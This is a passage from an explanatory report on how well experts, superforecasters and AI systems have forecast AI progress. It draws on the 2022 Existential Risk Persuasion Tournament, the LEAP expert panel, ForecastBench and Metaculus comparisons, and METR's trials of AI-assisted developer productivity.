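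This reversed Steinhardt's earlier low opinion of researchers, which he had based on hallway conversations. He guessed that the difference came partly from selection, since people willing to register a forecast may be more accurate than their colleagues, and partly from effort, since the tournament asked for formal probabilities and paid a little for accuracy. Still, his ranking relied on two benchmarks, and he used another forecast in place of the 2024 results.

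### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

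Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Participants could win prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy, according to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030.

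The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only about 30 were AI specialists, and Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, doubted how much some of them knew. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him recalling that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he saw only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say the sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

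Months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The next table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. It shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the AI progress that actually happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students.

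| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probabilities in the first three rows are presumably for a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would have a tiny probability. Experts gave more probability to what happened in all four cases, which supports Steinhardt's provisional ranking. One reason may be that, as McCluskey remembered, many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same sort of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments with AI.

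### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. That is roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100 people.

Four questions can show a large gap without having much effect on an average of 38. To see this, treat each AI outcome as a yes-or-no event. The probabilities in the table then give average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Spread over 38 questions, the experts' advantage is only 0.025 per question. The superforecasters could cancel it by scoring 0.028 better on each of the other 34. If those were all events that didn't happen, it would be enough for the superforecasters to say 5%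 each time while the experts said 18%. (The institute's accuracy scores work differently, so these figures only illustrate the dilution.)

The superforecasters made up some ground on the climate questions, where they overestimated progress by less than the experts did. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

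Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were less so. They expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. The tie therefore depends partly on the mix of questions. The experts might have clearly won a tournament with 30 AI questions and four on climate, at least over these years.

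### Simple trends and median forecasts

The individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Members of the public did much worse, with an average accuracy 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, equivalent to falling from 50th to 97th place out of 100.

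When forecasters fail to beat a trend line, their adjustments to the trend didn't improve accuracy on average. They may still have known something, since the trend is itself a good forecast for many quantities. A simple algorithm wouldn't necessarily have done better on AI. When Steinhardt's contest began, a no-change forecast for MATH would have been 6.9%, further from the actual 50.3% than Hypermind's 12.7%. Researchers had tested only a few models on this new benchmark, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

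Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster from 50th to about 16th place out of 100. That improvement was several times the difference between the groups, so an organiser would have gained more by combining many forecasts than by choosing the right kind of forecaster. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

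However, combining forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose forecasts of a benchmark score are 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single forecast then has an average squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. Averaging 80 independent forecasts reduces this to about 101, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 100. On the AI questions, most of the superforecasters were wrong in the same direction.

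### A lasting bias or one surprise?

The four results went in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence of a pattern than four independent results would be. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure language models, and a better model tends to score higher on all three. In June 2023, versions of GPT-4 held the records on MATH and MMLU. If the four outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The participants also made all their forecasts during the same few months, before the release of ChatGPT.

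The three benchmark questions are also fairer evidence than the Olympiad question because they had fixed dates. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. If AI did not win until 2035, later than many expected, the question would still be open and nobody would be counting it as an error in the other direction.

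The experts' record on those three benchmarks isn't especially bad. They gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to scores at least as high as the actual ones, and a calibrated forecaster's probabilities for such scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the benchmarks were independent, a calibrated group would give probabilities this low about 28% of the time, according to Fisher's method, which multiplies the three together. Probabilities as low as the superforecasters' 9%, 7% and 20% would occur only about 4% of the time. If the three scores always rose together, though, there would be just one surprise to explain, with a probability of roughly one in eight for the superforecasters and three in ten for the experts.

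Comparing contests gives better evidence of a lasting bias. Hypermind's forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU a year before the tournament, and they underestimated MMLU again even after seeing their first error. At least one tournament participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the final forecasts were too low. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while a leak reported by Astral Codex Ten put GPT-4's cost at $63 million. This error isn't independent of the benchmark results, because expensive training was one reason GPT-4 did so well.

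There is also evidence that forecasters can correct themselves. After Minerva, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd both made reasonable forecasts for 2023, though Steinhardt's was slightly too high for MATH. Forecasters also did not underestimate every kind of AI progress, as Hypermind's forecasters overestimated how much models would improve at classifying altered images.

Together, the contests make it likely that generalist forecasters underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, and that this was more than bad luck on one benchmark. They are much weaker evidence about forecasters today, who have seen these errors and may have corrected or even overcorrected them. The gap between 9.7% and 24.6% is therefore not a reliable measure of how far to adjust a new forecast. Testing whether the bias has lasted requires forecasts from several years, on questions with fixed dates and about more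 than one kind of AI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust by seeing who was accurate in the short run. This mattered because the groups disagreed so much about the long run. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (defined as reducing the population below 5,000), while the median AI expert gave 3%. If people with low estimates had been more accurate on the 38 resolved questions, there would have been a reason to favour the lower figure.

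The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The results therefore give no good reason to expect the most accurate quarter of participants to hold a particular view of AI risk. They also don't support using the superforecasters' general track record to dismiss the experts' 3% estimate.

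A weak relationship could still exist, because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose participants' scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with their scores on a second, similar set of questions. A true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3). With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so this one would fall short more often than not.

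A mixed set of questions may also measure the wrong skill. Forecasters get credit for being right about hydrogen prices, though this is weak evidence that they understand AI. Counting only the AI questions would favour the experts, who were also more worried about extinction. But it would rank people on very few outcomes, most of them connected, and anyone who expected fast progress in everything would have done well.

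Knowing future benchmark scores exactly might not settle the argument about risk. According to a passage from the tournament's original report, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the groups differed little or not at all in their forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for 2030. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI exists by 2070, and AI experts gave 6%. So a large part of their disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, which no benchmark question in the tournament tested.

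Hadshar reports that in both groups, participants with better reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted others' forecasts more accurately, tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, but that group had only five people. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other participants were, which would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI. The superforecasters' advantage over experts in reciprocal scoring also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years.

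The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and researchers can then compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

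## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made all their forecasts within a few months in 2022, so the tournament can't show whether they later learned from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025, and Murphy and colleagues planned to run monthly surveys for at least three years and to start repeating old questions in the second year. The tenth wave closed in July 2026.

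### What repeated questions add

When two one-off surveys give different results, either people have changed their minds or different people have answered. Suppose half of a field expects human-level AI in 2040 and the other half expects it in 2060. If both halves respond equally, the average is 2050. If three quarters of the next survey's respondents come from the first half, the average falls to 2045 without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts' surveys have this weakness because the group widened its recruitment in the same year that the forecasts moved most. A panel surveys the same people each time, so researchers can compare each person's new answer with their old one.

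Repeated surveys also build a record of each panelist's accuracy. The tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk, but it measured accuracy on only 38 resolved questions. LEAP keeps adding short-run questions, so its measure of each panelist's skill should become less noisy.

A panel can become less representative over time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves, out of roughly 400 on the panel at launch. If people who think AI is overhyped are more likely to drop out, the remaining panel will expect faster progress than the original one did. Panelists also see the group's results and spend hours thinking about AI forecasts, which may make them more accurate but also makes them less typical of the experts they are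 supposed to represent.

### Members, incentives and rationales

At launch, LEAP had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues recruited experts from four groups: computer scientists who were highly cited or had top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. They also added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invited experts recommend others, which led to another 172 invitations. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 of the 277 experts who answered (over a third) worked in policy, 63 in computer science, 60 in economics and 57 in industry, though the four groups' forecasts rarely differed much.

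Most earlier surveys of AI experts paid participants a fixed amount or nothing. LEAP also ties pay to accuracy, using proper scoring rules on questions that resolve soon enough. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The Pew Research Center, by comparison, aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its main opinion panel. LEAP shows panelists past data for each question so they don't have to spend this time looking up basic facts.

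Panelists also write short explanations of their forecasts, called rationales. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of them, about a million from the public. Rationales can reveal disagreements that don't show up in the forecasts. In the fourth wave, for example, some panelists attributed the high valuations of AI companies to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enormous revenue without much hiring. People with these two views can give the same forecast for next year's valuations.

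Panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts for numerical questions, so Murphy and colleagues can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Suppose one expert expects a benchmark score of about 60 and another expects about 80, each with a standard deviation of 10. The average variance within their forecasts is 100, and the variance between their central forecasts is also 100, so each accounts for half of the total. Among LEAP's experts, 49% of the variation was within forecasters and 51% was between them, so about half of the uncertainty would remain even if a debate made everyone agree.

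### Forecasts beside outcomes

No official scoring of the whole panel appears to be available yet, but some outcomes are known. The institute has reported early results for a coding benchmark in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and for METR's time horizon in its report on the eighth wave. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, covers more questions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), where he scores his own forecasts along with other people's. He had argued publicly for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so his conclusion fits that view, but he also describes his own errors.

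| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far | Source of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%; 53% in Todd's account | Forecasting Research Institute; Todd |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
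| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

The largest error was on FrontierMath, where AI passed the experts' central forecast for 2030 about four years early. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030. Todd's forecast for 2030 was among the highest, at 97%, but he expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. The official result could still differ from the figure Todd gives, because LEAP's criteria call for the original problems if Epoch AI changes them.

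LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The panel made its forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, which the median expert had expected only by the end of 2030. However, a reader commented on the institute's report that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Todd's 53% would mean eight. When the panel made its forecasts, the leading models had each solved one problem, and the experts' 14% meant they expected about one more. With five successes out of 15, a 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate runs from 12% to 62%. The forecast was clearly too low for the question as written, but the score is much weaker evidence of how far the models had improved.

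The time-horizon forecasts could still prove right. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Doubling every seven months would raise it to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches the median expert's forecast. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon had instead doubled every four months from April, it would reach 6.4 hours by December, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The final figure also depends on which models METR tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements can come some time after a model's release and that METR skips some releases.

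The question about work hours shows how past data can mislead forecasters. LEAP told panelists that AI assisted about 2% of US work hours in November 2024, so the median forecast of 4% for 2025 implied a doubling. The researchers who made the 2% estimate later revised it to a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. From that midpoint, a rise to 5.7% is growth of only about 40%. The experts therefore underestimated the level but may have overestimated the growth. Their forecasts of 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, reported in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, could still be accurate.

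Most of these questions, like AI Impacts' milestones, could only have shown underestimates before their deadlines, and the three technical ones largely measure the same improvement in the same models. But neither point can explain a four-year miss on FrontierMath. The tournament did not settle whether forecasters had corrected their earlier bias, and LEAP suggests that they had not by late 2025, at least on benchmarks.

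Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, a mistake that working in logits is meant to prevent. By his count, three of his five LEAP forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the other two were too low. If he used the panel's usual range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a calibrated forecaster should expect about two misses out of five. Several of the five questions remain open.

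### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have only small effects on employment and GDP by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Murphy and colleagues likewise described the overall effect on employment as small when they launched LEAP, although they cited some evidence of less entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. A correct forecast of little change is weaker evidence of skill than a correct forecast of a sudden jump. Even so, people who noticed that benchmarks were running ahead of forecasts and moved up their dates for mass unemployment accordingly would have made their forecasts worse. (A separate study of AI's economic effects comes up in the section on collaborations.)

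Some questions came close to resolving in ways that would have surprised the panel. In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who forecast early government intervention might reasonably feel vindicated, but will get no credit unless a government acts before a release.

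Mathematics may provide a larger surprise. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. Todd believes AI solved one in September 2026, though he notes formal validation could take years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

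### How views have changed

The first question that LEAP repeated concerns AI's overall impact by 2040. Panelists assign probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

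| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, so the change doesn't come from new members. Some people's answers moved further than the averages, in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more. Surveying different people each time would have shown only the small net rise. Some of the movement is probably noise, because people without firm opinions will give different answers on different days. A third round would help distinguish noise from real change, since people who have changed their minds should stay near their second answer.

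Superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as experts did. In the first waves they expected slightly less progress than experts overall, but by spring 2026 they expected more on some questions. Their median date for a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts to the AI progress that occurred.

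LEAP also asked about AGI in its eighth wave. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

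Someone who holds exactly the median expert's views gives AGI only a 40% chance of existing by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI will probably exist. The definition is also demanding, since a system could outperform excellent lawyers, programmers and accountants and still fail to meet it because of one occupation. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence is earlier, at 2042, even though its definition includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But LEAP requires machines to beat unusually good professionals and a majority of the panel to agree that they do, so the gap may be due as much to differences in the questions as to differences in the respondents.

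Recent waves have relied more on conditional forecasts. In the ninth, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The tenth wave covered AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected annual growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. Panelists expected average life satisfaction to barely change in any scenario. Only one scenario can come true, so the institute can never check the forecasts for the others and can't directly measure how much the speed of AI progress matters.

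### When will AI match superforecasters?

In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI systems would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark for AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median forecasts as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' scores. ForecastBench generates its dataset questions automatically from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict, and takes its market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Nobody knows the answers when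 the systems make their forecasts, so the systems can't have learned them in training.

The leading system came from a company called Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and gives a final probability. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some other AI forecasting firms re-run their systems on old questions, using only information from the time, and change the instructions to see whether the forecasts improve, which human forecasters can't do because they can't forget what happened.

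The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. These values are too high to show a difference in accuracy, but they don't establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute says its results fit AI being level with superforecasters better than AI being ahead.

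Picking the best of many systems also exaggerates its skill. One LEAP panelist predicted that, with enough attempts, some system would eventually pass the superforecasters' score by chance. Suppose 20 systems are each one standard error worse than superforecasters. Each has a 16% chance of scoring higher by luck. If their errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did so. The real chance is lower because the systems' errors are correlated, but the winner's score would still overstate its skill.

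### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the July comparison was unfair to superforecasters. It repeats Hatch's complaint about the age of their forecasts, which date from 2024. It also objects that they worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

Good Judgment adds that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also suspects that AI systems may be copying the market. In an earlier test by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Repeating a good market's price would earn a good score without independent judgment.

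The institute had already acknowledged the problem with the old baseline and had planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The old baseline is a median of many superforecasters' forecasts, so it includes some of the benefit of a group. It is unknown how much the baseline would have improved with discussion and updating.

Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still ahead is weaker. It says they beat both the market and an AI system in September 2025, when they gave a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, which it did, while the market was in the low 90s. But a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens, so the superforecasters gained very little from being more confident, and one decision isn't enough to tell whether that confidence was justified.

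### Metaculus's fresh comparison

FutureEval, a benchmark run by Metaculus, avoids the problem of an old baseline. Each season, ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions, and Metaculus compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part and the tournament had 297 scored questions. The professionals answered some of them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes two other parts of the benchmark: a leaderboard of standard models that all receive the same instructions, and tournaments in which developers' bots compete for $175,000 a year.

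The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Negative scores mean the professionals did better. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and the last is calculated from the p-value Wilson reports.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
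| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, so it is very close to what one would expect from two equally good teams. The interval includes a moderate advantage for either side but excludes a lead as large as the professionals had in the first half of 2025. Good Judgment was right to prefer fresh human forecasts, but those forecasts lead to much the same conclusion as ForecastBench. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

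In the summer, four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the team of the ten best bots, so parity with the professionals applies only to the strongest bots.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others finished second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, though its author works with one of the competing AI firms. He attributes the systems' success mainly to speed and thoroughness. For one question, the firm's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

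If the panel had known these results, it would probably have given earlier dates. But the LEAP question was about when AI would beat superforecasters, so a tie doesn't settle it.

### Conditional forecasts

AI systems that reach parity on ordinary questions may still lag on conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with the institute's staff in 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. They didn't seem to fully understand what it meant to suppose that something had happened. The staff thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but expected them to improve gradually. The staff had no current measurement and were preparing a new test.

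Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead policymakers, because it doesn't measure the policy's effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next major AI model is dangerous. Governments would restrict a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A restriction would cut the chance of a serious cyberattack from 30% to 20% if the model is dangerous and from 6% to 4% if it is safe. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 15% chance of an attack if governments restrict the model and 7% if they don't. The restriction appears to double the risk because governments restrict dangerous models more often, although it reduces the risk from either kind of model.

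LEAP's conditional forecasts can be misread in the same way. The experts put the risk of catastrophe five times as high if progress is rapid, but part of that gap may reflect other differences between the scenarios, such as weaker regulation. An AI system could address this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which would be too much work for a human panel. The institute's researchers are testing this approach in Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, where, unlike in real history, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect.

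### Can AI systems forecast AI progress?

Few tests measure how well AI systems forecast AI progress. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but its headline scores combine them with questions about geopolitics, health and other subjects. A system could therefore score well overall while forecasting AI poorly. Similarly, experts and superforecasters tied overall in the 2022 tournament but differed on AI benchmarks.

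Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some of the experts it consulted think this could be one large correlated error, since most AI capabilities improve together, and expect future forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly, which works almost everywhere else, gives estimates that are too low for AI. The errors in LEAP make the second explanation more plausible, because they came three years after those in the 2022 tournament and on harder benchmarks. However, both sets of errors involve the same run of improving language models.

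AI systems are starting to take over some of the panel's work. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which regularly collects forecasts from four leading models and reports the median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' first estimate of the chance that an AI-caused catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 as 6%, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. LEAP's experts gave 2% on a similar question. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. Because the models were trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, their forecasts provide less evidence than four independent forecasts would.

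The same models also forecast the highest score that any AI system will have on 10 March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their median forecast was 176. Unlike their estimates of catastrophe, this forecast directly concerns AI progress and will resolve within six months of being made.

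## Forecasts recorded before a controlled trial

No one can ever check LEAP's forecasts for scenarios that don't come true. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem on a small scale. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get an AI tool, so they can see what happens both with and without it, and any difference beyond luck is due to the tool. If experts predict both results in advance, organisers can score both predictions. The trial's main outcome is a precise resolution criterion, and the answer is usually known within months, but it covers only the tools, tasks and people in the trial.

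### Developers who expected AI to save time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. They worked on 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025.

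| Source | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

On a task that takes two hours without AI, the machine-learning experts expected AI to save about 46 minutes. Instead it cost about 23.

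The experts' forecasts were reasonable given earlier research. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments that found speed-ups of 56% and 21%, and the experts' forecasts were almost exactly halfway between the two. But in one of those experiments, developers wrote a basic web server from scratch. METR's developers were changing projects they already knew well, which averaged over a million lines of code. The experts had read a detailed description of the trial, so they could have allowed for this difference.

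Becker and colleagues found some evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI all contributed to the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI suggested. However, the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly.

The developers' forecasts were better than the averages suggest. Their estimates of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it didn't slow them down. They could tell where AI would help more, but they overestimated how much it would help overall.

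The experts each gave a single number without a range, so their forecasts don't show whether they considered a slowdown plausible. The payment rule was also slightly improper. The experts predicted the ratio of time without AI to time with AI, and most could earn $50 × (1 − error²), but never less than zero. If an expert thought the ratio was equally likely to be 1 or 3, reporting the average, 2, would earn nothing either way, while reporting 1 would give an even chance of $50. The flaw affects only experts who thought they might be off by more than 1, so it probably doesn't explain much of the forecasting error.

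### Why METR changed the design

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that in this trial AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It reduced completion time by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

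METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while AI agents ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

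A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it would help most. If they withheld one task in three, and AI would have halved the time on those, a measured saving of 4% would correspond to a true saving of about 19%. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates savings of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favour large speed-ups.

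The 2025 forecasts were about early-2025 tools, so these later results don't make them more accurate. But the results show how quickly the answer to such a question can go out of date.

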